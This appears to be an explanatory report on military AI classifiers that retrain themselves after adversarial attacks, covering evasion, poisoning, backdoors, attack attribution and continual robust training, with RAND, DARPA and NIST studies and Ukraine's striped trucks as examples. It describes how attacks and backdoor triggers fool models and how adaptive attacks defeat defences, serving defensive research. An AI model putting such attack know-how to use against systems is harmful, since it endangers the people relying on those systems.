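# Adaptive self-training of military AI systems under adversarial attack

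## What does it mean for a military AI system to train itself under attack?

In self-training under attack, an AI system already in service uses the attacks it has met to update itself with little or no human help. Adversarial attacks are deliberate attempts to make an AI system err by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the model itself. Civilian systems face them too, but a military system faces an opponent with the time and motive to keep inventing new ones, and it often operates on ground that the opponent controls. Alhajjar (2022) makes this point in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre.

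A case from the war in Ukraine shows the problem. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, June 2026), a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report, describes Russian military vehicles painted with vivid stripes, similar to First World War dazzle camouflage, to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. He expected any particular paint job to work only briefly. *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026), an article in the Croatian daily *Jutarnji list*, reports that many doubt the stripes work at all, because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

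The stripes would stop working soon only if somebody on the Ukrainian side notices them, collects pictures of them, retrains the classifier and sends the new version to the drones. With self-training, the software would do some or all of that work.

### The attacks, and what the attacker knows

The standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released a new draft on 9 November 2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it emphasizes agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the settled definitions are still those in the edition it builds on, also titled *Adversarial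 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. The striped trucks are an example. Most of the research literature deals with adversarial examples, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as inputs whose classification an attacker can change at will, often by a change too small for a person to notice. The zebra stripes are easy to see, but they exploit a similar weakness. The model learned what trucks look like from a limited set of pictures, and the attacker has presented it with something unlike them.

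Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker inserts or modifies training samples (data poisoning) or changes the model's parameters directly (model poisoning). In The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, Shaza Arif gives the example of sonar, where poisoned data could leave a classifier unable to tell friendly ships from hostile ones. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a recogniser might pass every acceptance test and miss only the trucks with a certain mark on the roof. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker must plant the pattern first and show it again in the field.

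If a model stops learning at delivery, poisoning is a concern for the laboratory and its suppliers. But when a model keeps learning in battle, some of its training data comes from the enemy, who may choose that data carefully to poison it.

The damage an attacker can do depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and its architecture (the layout of the neural network). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. An enemy army can seldom submit test images to a drone's classifier, but it can see which of its trucks get hit. Many real attackers have knowledge between these extremes and are called grey-box attackers. An attacker without access to the target can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack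 on the target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

White-box analysis also covers adaptive attacks, which attackers design to beat the specific defence in place. Vassilev and colleagues want every new defence tested against adaptive attacks, because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 of these defences in one study. An enemy at war adapts by default, so a countermeasure that works only against earlier attacks will soon stop working.

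### What the attacks achieve, on a computer and in the desert

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, examines how much of this matters to an armed force. In its test case, one side, "Blue", uses AI to search for a valuable asset belonging to "Red", while Red tries to hide it.

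They began with knowledge. Blue's model was a small neural network that sorted tiny images (32 by 32 pixels) into ten classes such as cars, trucks and ships, and it got 73% of them right. Red attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates, for every pixel, the direction of change that would increase the model's error, and then moves all the pixels a small step that way. Where Red lacked Blue's model, it trained a substitute. The more Red knew, the better the attack generally worked:

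| What Red has | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the architecture (black-box) | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |

With ten equally common classes, blind guessing would score 10%. Blue's model scored below that when Red had full knowledge. When Red had no knowledge, the model scored ten percentage points higher, which was still not far above chance. Even when the researchers heavily blurred Red's training images to mimic an enemy with different sensors, Blue's accuracy recovered only to 20%.

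These figures are a poor guide to battlefield results. The network was deliberately simple, and Red could digitally alter every pixel of the image, which an enemy limited to painting physical objects cannot do. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the images were so uniform that Red's substitute closely resembled Blue's model. They presented the experiment as a demonstration that knowledge matters and advised the US Department of Defense to repeat it on the models the department uses.

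For their physical test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property of dense foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. In some of the footage, adversarial patches, which are printed patterns computed to confuse a detector, were fixed to the Jeep or laid on the ground along its route. The test favored the attacker, who had complete knowledge of the three detection models. On a computer, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the desert, they distracted the models when the drone flew low, in one case making the Jeep register as two objects, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, at the distances from which military aircraft watch the ground, an attacker would need a patch at least the size of a football field, too large to put on anything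 that moves.

They also calculated that if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames in a video running at 30 frames a second, Blue would still get a correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average, enough to keep track of a vehicle. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which seems generous to Blue, because a pattern that fools a model in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

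The RAND researchers concluded overall that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies. They left out decoys and attacks that reach the model digitally through a breached network. Their result also doesn't settle whether zebra paint works. They counted as adversarial attacks only those that use AI techniques to fool a classifier, and stripes require no computation or knowledge of the enemy's model. They also had distant surveillance in mind, but a small attack drone has to come close to its target, so it passes through the heights at which the patches had some effect.

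Some evidence suggests that crude attacks deserve more attention than sophisticated ones. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a system that identifies speakers by voice, a state-of-the-art computed attack lowered its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while recording the voice at a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Vassilev and colleagues describe a civilian case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation. A military system that practised only on computed perturbations would be poorly prepared for these simpler attacks.

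### The loop

Zhang and colleagues based their account of the defence on the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US strategist John Boyd and on the radio and radar contest of the Second World War. In their reading, that contest depended on how quickly a side could recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and field a replacement. For an AI system under attack, the work divides into five steps, which the striped trucks can illustrate.

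1. Detect the attack. The classifier reports nothing where there is a truck, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere: an operator watching the feed, another sensor, or a statistical alert that a busy road has gone quiet.
2. Infer the method. Perhaps the stripes are to blame, but perhaps the lens is dirty, the vehicle is a new type, or someone has tampered with the model. This step is attack attribution, in the sense of working out how the attack was made and not who made it.
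3. Build a countermeasure. That might be retraining on striped trucks and on invented variants of them, or a change in how the system processes images before it classifies them.
4. Test it. The new version must find striped trucks without losing plain ones, and without mistaking a striped road barrier for a truck.
5. Deploy it to every drone that needs it.

RAND's diagram gives estimated timescales for three stages. Detection time is "highly variable" and depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks, or on statistical alerts. Developing patches, other countermeasures and new tactics takes days to weeks. Sending out a software update takes hours, though training personnel takes weeks. The "days to weeks" includes inferring the method and testing the fix, which have no separate estimates, although an automated system would have to do each of them explicitly.

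Zhang and colleagues write that once Blue has detected an attack, it is "often trivial" to update a model against that specific example. Their experiment with synthetic aperture radar is consistent with this. This kind of radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving sensor collects, and a corner reflector, a cheap piece of angled metal, appears in it as a bright spot. When the researchers simulated a one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle, their detector's score for finding and correctly identifying vehicles fell from 57 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 100. After they retrained it on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56.

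That is an almost complete recovery, but on the easiest version of the problem. The same researchers built the attack and the countermeasure, so they didn't have to detect the attack or infer how it worked, and the second test used the same trick the detector had just been trained on. They did not try larger reflectors, which they expected could obscure a scene fully, and retraining can't recover a signal that the sensor never received. It is fair to call patching a known example "trivial", but the word doesn't describe the work of finding that example or stopping the next one.

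Some attacks are harder to find than others. In RAND's scenario, humans review the objects that the AI reports. When a decoy causes a false alarm, the reviewer recognizes the error, and Blue can immediately train on the new enemy examples. But the AI does not report a hidden truck, so no reviewer sees it. A system that learned only from its own experience would therefore learn much about decoys and very little about concealment. Automatic detection is not a dependable way to fill this gap. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that withstands them.

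### What self-training under attack is not

Developers have long used adversarial training, in which they repeatedly generate attacks against a model while it is still learning and add them, correctly labeled, to the training data. Stronger attacks make the model more resilient, but the method usually makes it somewhat less accurate on clean inputs and takes considerable computing. Alhajjar recommended the method to NATO forces, giving the example of training a model on stop signs that already have an attacker's stickers on them. This training normally happens before deployment and prepares the model for attacks that someone anticipated.

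After deployment, people can run the loop themselves, which is what "updating" a model usually means. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system withstands every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends a permanent routine in which red teams look for new attacks before real attackers find them, developers keep hardening the guardrails, and operators plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. This routine also applies to radars and cameras, although the proof concerns prompts in human language and does not carry over to them directly. RAND had already advised a similar practice, in which staff watch the algorithms for patterns of failure and respond quickly.

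That differs from self-training in degree. A system might collect the examples, build a candidate fix and wait for an engineer's approval, or it might install the fix on its own. The argument for removing the engineer is speed. Arif, in The Forge, calls a human in the loop a primary and effective safeguard against adversarial attack, but concedes that it risks losing the speed that made armed forces want AI.

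The term "self-training" can also cause confusion because in machine learning it usually means that a model learns from a small set of labelled examples, guesses the labels of a much larger unlabelled set, and then trains on its own guesses. This form of semi-supervised learning can work well when the guesses are mostly right, but under attack they are wrong in the cases that matter. A recogniser that misses a striped truck would label the frame "empty road", and the next version would become more confident that striped trucks are road. A system that trains itself under attack therefore needs correct labels from outside the model, whether from a second sensor, an operator's correction or the discovery of a truck that the software missed.

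In RAND's reflector test, the researchers had that answer, knew the method of attack and could take as much time as they wanted. A fielded system would have none of these advantages, which raises three questions. The first is whether it can infer from an attack how the enemy made it. If it can't, it can patch only the examples it has already seen. The second is whether it can adapt in time, since people need days to weeks to develop a patch and the enemy can change the attack with another coat of paint. The third is whether ten attacks would make the system harder to fool in general, or only teach it to recognise ten patterns and perhaps make it worse at spotting a plain green truck.

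## Can a system infer from an attack how it was made?

In the laboratory, a trained classifier can usually identify the algorithm that altered a digital image if it was trained on many images altered by that algorithm. It does much worse with unfamiliar methods. In the main experiments, the attacker altered an image file, whereas an enemy in the field has to alter a physical object, such as a truck, before a camera photographs it.

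### What DARPA asked for

Much of the research responds to a July 2020 call from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for an effort named Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, or RED. According to DARPA's *RED*, the aim was to automatically identify the "toolchains" behind deceptive attacks, which are the tools and processes used to produce them. The call covered faked video, audio and text meant to deceive people, as well as adversarial attacks on machine learning. The first phase would produce algorithms that identify a toolchain, and the second would build large databases of toolchains.

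Route Fifty's trade-press article *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) describes DARPA's example of an analyst reviewing a video in which an attacker has secretly changed somebody's identity. The system would isolate the altered data, compare it with the output of known deepfake algorithms, and judge whether the tool was public, a modified version of a public one, or new. DARPA thought this would reveal something about the attacker, since a small change to a public tool implies enough skill to modify it, while an unknown tool may imply a highly skilled attacker with significant resources. It also expected the answer to suggest which defences would work best, which is more useful to a system that has to repair itself.

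DARPA's longer-term goals were harder. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the agency wanted techniques that need little or no prior knowledge of a toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks, and group related attacks automatically. An armed force would need something close to this, because it would not have thousands of labelled samples of a new attack. Most of the studies that followed started with that many labelled samples of old attacks.

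### Recovering the perturbation

Write x for a clean image, x′ for the attacked version and δ (delta) for the perturbation, the small change that the attacker added to the pixels. Then

x′ = x + δ.

In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) write the attacker's change to an image as δ = A(x, f, ε). The attack algorithm A takes the image x, the model f that the attacker wants to fool, and a bound ε (epsilon) on the size of the change. In the most common version, ε limits how much any single pixel can change, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Attribution means inferring A, f and ε from the altered image x′.

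If the defender had the clean image, subtracting it from the attacked image x′ would give the perturbation δ exactly. The defender normally has only x′, so has to estimate the clean image, x̂, and subtract that instead, which gives the estimate δ̂ = x′ − x̂.

The method of estimating the perturbation that requires the least computation uses JPEG image compression, which discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, compressed each attacked image, subtracted the result from the attacked image, and called the difference a fingerprint. The fingerprint is rough because it also contains some genuine detail of the scene.

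Gong and colleagues, whose work DARPA funded, trained a neural network to turn attacked photographs back into clean ones, using pairs of both from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Their baseline minimised only the pixel difference between the restored and clean images. Its restored images were closer to the clean ones, pixel by pixel, than those of the other methods they tried, yet the model under attack gave only 42.8% of them the same label as the clean image. A perturbation is tiny by design, so a network can remove most of it and closely match the clean pixels, but still leave the part that changes the label.

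They then added a second requirement to the training. A classifier had to give the restored image the same label as the clean image, and adding the estimated perturbation to the clean image had to cause the same misclassification as the real attack. They also cropped, padded and spliced the training images to make the method generalise. Agreement on the restored images rose to 85.7%, although pixel error increased. The estimated perturbation reproduced the attack's effect in 80.4% of cases.

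The network worked against some attacks that were not in its training data. On AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that researchers use as a benchmark, 94.6% of restored images were labeled correctly. That fell to 36.3% when Gong and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who knew the restoring network and computed perturbations that would still work after restoration. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may well have that knowledge.

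### Naming the method and its settings

A second network can try to classify the attack, with or without an estimate of δ. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a network that sorted images into 13 classes. One class was for untouched images, and the other 12 covered two algorithms at several settings, each aimed at two standard image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. The algorithms were the fast gradient sign method, which RAND also used, and projected gradient descent, which takes the same kind of step many times and trims the result to stay within the bound. The simplest version of the system classified 92.8% of images correctly.

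The confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gave each label to images of each true class, shows that it identified projected gradient descent correctly 95% to 100% of the time. It did worst on the faintest single-step attack against VGG16, where it was right 70.4% of the time and labelled 24.4% of the attacked images clean. It also mislabelled 11% of clean images as that attack. Another version counted how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels. This made it better at recognising clean images, but it wrongly attributed about three quarters of the faint VGG16 attacks to ResNet50.

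The network was less successful at estimating an attack's settings. Goebel and colleagues trained it only on the extreme values of each setting, leaving it to interpolate the values in between. Attacks had 8, 12 or 16 steps, and the best version of the network had a typical error (root mean square) of 3.42 steps. If the three values were equally common, always answering "12" would have given an error of about 3.3, so the network had learned nothing useful about that setting. It did somewhat better on step size, which was 1, 2 or 3. Its errors on projected gradient descent ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.82 for always guessing 2.

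Attack algorithms can leave different signatures even when they pursue the same goal under the same limits, because there are many ways to make a system misclassify an image and each algorithm tends to use its own. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, found that the algorithms differ in which parts of the image and of the network they affect.

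Nicholson and Emanuele, also with DARPA funding, measured how much of that signature remains when the perturbation has to be estimated. They used five attacks, four of them at four strengths each, for 17 classes in all. Guessing would score about 6%. A network given the true perturbation identified both the attack and its strength 99.4% of the time. Given only the attacked images, it scored 54.8%, with large differences between training runs. With the JPEG fingerprints it scored 85.05%, or 84.49% when they compressed the images more heavily. So δ contains nearly all the information needed to identify the attack, and the defender loses a good part of it by not knowing x. The loss grew when they added four weaker settings of one attack. Accuracy fell to 97.2% with true perturbations and to 72.1% with fingerprints.

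Attack strength helps explain why other results from 2023 differ. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, identified the algorithm correctly in 99.8% of ImageNet cases, while Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, did so in 80.1%. Guo and colleagues had to distinguish only three algorithms, and for two of them they let pixels change by anything from 10 to 200 steps out of 255, which at the upper end would wreck the picture. Ambati and colleagues had 13 attacks, and those with the same kind of bound changed no pixel by more than 16 steps. For the fast gradient sign method alone, their accuracy rose from 74.9% at a strength of 2 steps to 94.5% at 16.

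A system's accuracy also depends on which algorithm made the attack. Guo and colleagues first tried a network that had to name the algorithm, the target model and the setting together, out of 300 combinations, before they settled on one with a separate output for each. The first network was right 94% of the time for the fast gradient sign method and 26% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will work.

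Results are better for crude attacks, the kind that did more damage than a computed one in RAND's voice test. Ambati and colleagues included blur, random noise and reduced contrast among their 13 attacks, and their network recognised these almost perfectly. But fog and a dirty lens also blur images and reduce contrast, and the experiment did not test whether the network could distinguish attacks from such natural causes.

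### Which model did the attacker practise on?

An enemy without access to a drone's classifier can train a substitute and develop the attack against that. A defender who could infer the substitute's design could make the drone's classifier less similar to it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tested whether attacked images reveal the design of the model used to make them. They trained models in 135 configurations, varying the architecture, the size of the image filters, the mathematical function inside each artificial neuron, and the share of connections removed. They then attacked these models with seven methods and trained a small network to infer a model's configuration from the attack.

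The figures below are for a fixed architecture. The network had to identify the other three properties, each with three possible values, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Attack | From the attacked image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| Square (random search) | 39% | 44% | 44% |

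Carlini-Wagner attacks contain almost complete information about the model, but the defender recovers only part of it, again because the clean image is unavailable. The Square attack reflects few of the model's peculiarities because it tries random changes and keeps those that help, without calculating how the model would respond to each pixel.

Yao and colleagues also found that attacks that transferred easily from one model to another were the hardest to trace to their source, because the models involved respond to changes in similar ways. This is a problem for defenders, since an enemy who must develop attacks on a substitute model needs them to transfer to the real target.

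### Different attackers, same attack

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves that different attackers can produce the same attack on a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Everything above assumes that an attack points to one attacker, and for these models that assumption is false. The paper describes an attacker by what it believes about the defender's model, which changes it can make and what it wants. For any observed attack and any choice of two of these, some value of the third makes that attack the attacker's best option.

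Suppose the crew of a zebra truck stripes its sides and leaves the roof plain. The truck looks the same whether they ran short of paint or believed that drones recognise trucks from the side.

Observing more attacks doesn't help when the model M is linear, because a perturbation δ changes the output by M(x + δ) − Mx = Mδ, regardless of the image x. The attacker's best δ is therefore the same every time, and later attacks add no information. With curved (polynomial) models, the best attack varies from input to input, so repeated attacks reveal more about the attacker. In experiments with these models, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's aims and abilities almost perfectly on synthetic data. They recovered the attacker's knowledge less well. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than the starting assumption, their score with 12 input features stayed near 0.5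 whether they supplied 100 attacks or 5,000.

Their more practical finding is that a wrong inference about the attacker can still be useful. The method searches for any attacker whose best moves match the observed attacks, and the defender then trains against that attacker. In one test on handwritten digits, the inferred knowledge was hardly closer to the truth than the starting assumption, yet training against the inferred attacker gave 95% to 97% of the benefit of training against the real one. Across the tests of inferred knowledge, the range was 89% to 100%. A self-training system therefore needs a model of the enemy that predicts the next attack, even if the model is false in ways that don't affect the prediction.

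The percentages make the method's benefit sound a little larger than it was. On the classification tasks where Choi and colleagues measured a benefit, perfect information about the attacker raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.02 to 0.065, so the method captured most of a small gain. They also assumed that the defender had the clean inputs and knew the general form of the attacker's calculation, and they used at most 30 input features, whereas an ordinary photograph has many thousands of pixels. The distinction between identifying an attacker and predicting one looks sound, but the figure of roughly 90% is unproven for anything like a drone's classifier.

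### Backdoors and poisoned data

Attacks on training leave traces in the model and its training data, so the defender has to look there. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on backdoors, also known as Trojans, which are behaviours hidden in a model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example, in which a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues learns to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA says the programme aimed to produce software that finds such behaviour before a model is deployed. Competing teams posted their results on a public leaderboard.

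The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes two methods that the teams converged on. One is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. In a simple form, a program searches for a small pattern that causes the model to give the same wrong answer when added to many different images. Fooling a sound model this way should take a large change. If a small patch is enough, the model is suspect and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger. The final report describes successes with this approach on both images and text.

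The other method, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, as *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) points out, and it works across several kinds of model. A buyer can use it to reject a bad model, but it does not recover the trigger. Inversion is more useful to a system that has to build a countermeasure, because the system can paste the recovered pattern onto correctly labelled images and retrain on them. A system that retrains in the field produces a new model with every update, so a check that TrojAI intended for use before deployment would have to run after each one.

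Sometimes the defender learns of the poisoning only when the model makes a suspicious mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) traces such a mistake back to the data that caused it. The method groups the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters and makes the model "unlearn" a group. If the mistake remains just as likely, that group did not cause it and is set aside. The process repeats until only the poisoned samples are left. The method requires keeping the training data, which is hard for a drone that learns from its own footage and has little storage.

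### New methods, cameras and imitators

Ambati and colleagues tested their system on attacks it had not seen in training, and it identified which of three broad families they belonged to 57.2% of the time. Yao and colleagues found that their network generalized between related attacks but did poorly on unrelated ones, though training on several types at once helped. Electronic-warfare systems have the same trouble with a radar that is missing from their library. As a partial solution, Gong and colleagues suggest finding the known attack that a new one most resembles and assuming that the two share properties. That might provide a starting point for a countermeasure, but a truly new method may not closely resemble any known one.

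The equation x′ = x + δ describes an edit to an image file, but when a camera records a painted truck, there is no clean file to edit because the stripes are part of the scene. Light, angle, distance and the lens all affect how the stripes appear in the image. Above roughly 100 feet, RAND's camera could no longer resolve the printed patches. Compression on a drone's video link would probably also remove much of the fine detail on which the JPEG fingerprint depends. However, physical attacks need much larger perturbations than digital ones, as Gong and colleagues note, and larger perturbations are easier to identify. The attribution studies described here used digital attacks, so the balance between these effects is unknown.

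An attacker who paints zebra stripes on a truck may not have used an algorithm, so the useful inference is that stripes hide trucks from the classifier. A system could test this by adding stripes to stored pictures of plain trucks and checking whether its classifier fails in the same way. This is less ambitious than recovering δ, and it is consistent with Choi and colleagues' lesson that a defender needs an explanation that reproduces the attack.

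Attackers may also try to hide how they made an attack. DARPA warned in 2020 that toolchains may include tools "that attempt to obscure deception". Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge that they did not test whether an attacker could alter an attack to make it hard to classify. The proof by Choi and colleagues gives some reason for concern. If different attackers can produce identical attacks by accident, an attacker can presumably imitate another on purpose, and an enemy might do this to steer a system towards the wrong countermeasure.

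### Detection has to come first

Attribution starts only after a person or a detector has flagged the input as an attack. Nicholson and Emanuele imagine a person who looks at the image and sees that the model got it wrong. An automatic system needs a detector, and when attacks are rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false.

In an invented example, a detector screens 10,000 images, of which 10 are attacked. It catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. On average, it flags 9.5 attacked images (10 × 0.95) and 99.9 clean ones (9,990 × 0.01), so under 9% of the flagged images are attacked.

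A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic compared with the early attribution work. The best detector that Goebel and colleagues built scored 97%, the average of its accuracy on attacked images (99.8%) and clean ones (94.1%). On the same 10,000 images, it would find all ten attacks but raise about 590 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real.

An attribution network trained only on attacks would then assign an algorithm to every one of those clean images, because it has no "clean" label. Guo and colleagues added one, and their accuracy at identifying the algorithm stayed at 99.8%, though many of their attacks were too strong to be easily mistaken for clean images.

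Alerts become more reliable as attacks become more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were attacked, the detector in the illustration would flag 950 of them and 90 clean ones, so 91% of alerts would be real. Alerts are therefore least reliable when an enemy first tries something new, which is when a quick diagnosis would be most useful. If a second sensor with the same error rates had to agree before the system raised an alert, the original case would produce about nine true alerts and one false one. This assumes that the two sensors err independently, but dust or an unfamiliar vehicle could easily confuse both.

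## How fast can a countermeasure be built, and what does it cost?

In laboratory experiments, retraining a small image classifier against an attack that the defender already understands takes a few hours. Zhang and colleagues allowed days to weeks for people to develop a countermeasure, so computing would account for little of the delay for a model of that size. A more serious problem is that a model that trains on a new attack tends to lose its resistance to old ones, and an enemy can return to an old attack as soon as it works again.

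### A goal with a deadline

Researchers usually measure robustness once, by attacking a model after it has been trained. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that this ignores what a defender does after learning of a new attack. They also doubted that any single model could resist every attack in advance. In an earlier benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence scored only 3.3% under the attack that was most effective against it. They proposed judging a defence partly by how quickly it recovers, and called one version of this goal continual adaptive robustness.

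The formal statement below follows Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Each attack P has a time T(P) at which the defender discovers it. The attacks known at time t form the set

K(t) = {P : T(P) ≤ t},

which can only grow. The model in service at time t is h_t. Its loss, L(h_t, t), is its average error when the attacker may choose, for each input, whichever attack in K(t) does the most damage. If the loss simply counts mistakes, it equals one minus the union accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model gets right under every attack in the set. The defender also chooses a grace period Δt (delta t) and two limits on the loss, a strict one, δ_known, and a looser one, δ_unknown. The defence must then satisfy

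- L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_unknown if the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago, and
- L(h_t, t) ≤ δ_known at all other times.

Suppose an army sets the grace period at two days and the limits at 0.7 and 0.4. On the day its analysts discover zebra stripes, the drones' classifier must still get 30% of images right when the enemy can use stripes or any older attack. Two days later it must get 60% right. The looser limit is also hard to meet, because the model needs some resistance to an attack it has never trained on.

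The definition sets an easier standard for the defender than a war would. The two-day grace period starts when the defender discovers the attack, which could be weeks after the enemy began using it. If the enemy introduces a new attack every day, the grace period never ends and the strict limit never applies. An army could then meet the definition indefinitely with a classifier that is right 30% of the time.

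It also assumes that the defender learns the attack's formulation, the rule for what the attacker can change and by how much. With that rule, a defender can generate as many training examples as it needs. Dai and colleagues (2024) describe a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the defender sees only the attacked inputs it encounters in use. A drone unit with six blurry frames of a striped truck is in that position. It can learn the rule only by working out what the six frames have in common.

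### Learning four attacks in turn

In their 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues gave the defender the formulation of each attack. Their main test used the same collection of tiny images as RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge, and introduced four attacks one at a time. The first limits the combined size of all pixel changes, the second bends the image slightly by moving pixels, the third limits how far any single pixel can change, and the fourth shifts the colours.

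The model was first trained on the first attack with ordinary adversarial training, for 100 passes through the data. When a new attack arrived, the model was fine-tuned for ten more passes, continuing from its existing parameters. The simplest version of fine-tuning used only the newest attack. The table gives the model's accuracy at each stage.

| Stage | Unaltered images | Combined change | Bending | Per-pixel change | Recolouring | Training time |
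|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on combined change | 91.17% | 69.7% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 8.68 hours |
| After fine-tuning on bending | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.5% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 2.78 hours |
| After fine-tuning on per-pixel change | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 1.57 hours |
| After fine-tuning on recolouring | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.6% | 69.03% | 3.11 hours |

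The first update, meant to counter bending, raised accuracy against it from almost nothing to 54.5% in under three hours. But accuracy fell by 24 points against the original attack, and it also fell on unaltered images. The second update restored the resistance to combined changes, probably because the two pixel-changing attacks are alike, but removed most of the resistance to bending. By the end, the model was nearly as vulnerable to bending as if it had never trained on it, and its union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.49%.

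This happens because the same parameters serve every task, and nothing in the newest training data penalises the model for getting worse at the others. The final model correctly classifies 90% of unaltered images and 69% of recoloured ones, so an engineer who tested it only on unaltered images and the latest attack would miss the problem and approve it. An enemy could then reuse an earlier attack, and it would work again.

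### Replaying old attacks

The obvious remedy is replay, in which the defender keeps the old attacks and mixes them into each update. Dai and colleagues tried two versions. One generates every known attack for every training image and trains on whichever does the most damage. The other uses one attack for each batch of images and picks an attack more often if the model has recently done badly against it.

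They also added a regularisation term, which is a penalty that discourages some unwanted property during training. Here the property is sensitivity. Let h(x) be the list of scores, one per class, that the model gives to image x before it picks the highest. The training then minimises

L + λR, where R is the average over images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖.

The maximum is over all altered images x′ that the attack allows, so R measures how far the attack can push the model's scores from their original values. The number λ (lambda) sets how much R matters compared with getting the labels right.

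The reason for the penalty is a theorem about any two attacks. If d₁ and d₂ are the average distances by which the attacks can push the scores, then with high probability the gap between the model's losses under the two attacks is at most

M(d₁ + d₂) + D.

M reflects how sharply the loss responds to a change in the scores, and D is an error term that shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model can't do much worse under one than under the other. But this requires the distance each attack can move the scores to be small, and before an attack is known, the defender can train only to reduce the distance for the attacks it has. Experiments are needed to tell whether this training also reduces the distance for the unknown attack.

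In this experiment, the penalty apparently helped the initial model resist bending, which it had never seen. The model scored 48.23% against bending with the penalty and 2.08% without it. With the penalty, accuracy on unaltered images was about two points lower, and the initial training took 17.17 hours, about twice as long as without it.

The next table compares the methods after all four attacks. Total time includes the initial training, and the models trained from scratch learned all four attacks together.

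| Method | Union accuracy | Time for the last update | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the newest attack only | 2.49% | 3.11 hours | 16.14 hours |
| Replay, one attack per batch | 29.44% | 2.34 hours | 15.69 hours |
| Replay, one attack per batch, with the penalty | 34.92% | 3.35 hours | 26.86 hours |
| Replay, worst attack for each image | 36.02% | 8.45 hours | 26.75 hours |
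| From scratch, a random attack per batch | 30.76% | 13.15 hours | 13.15 hours |
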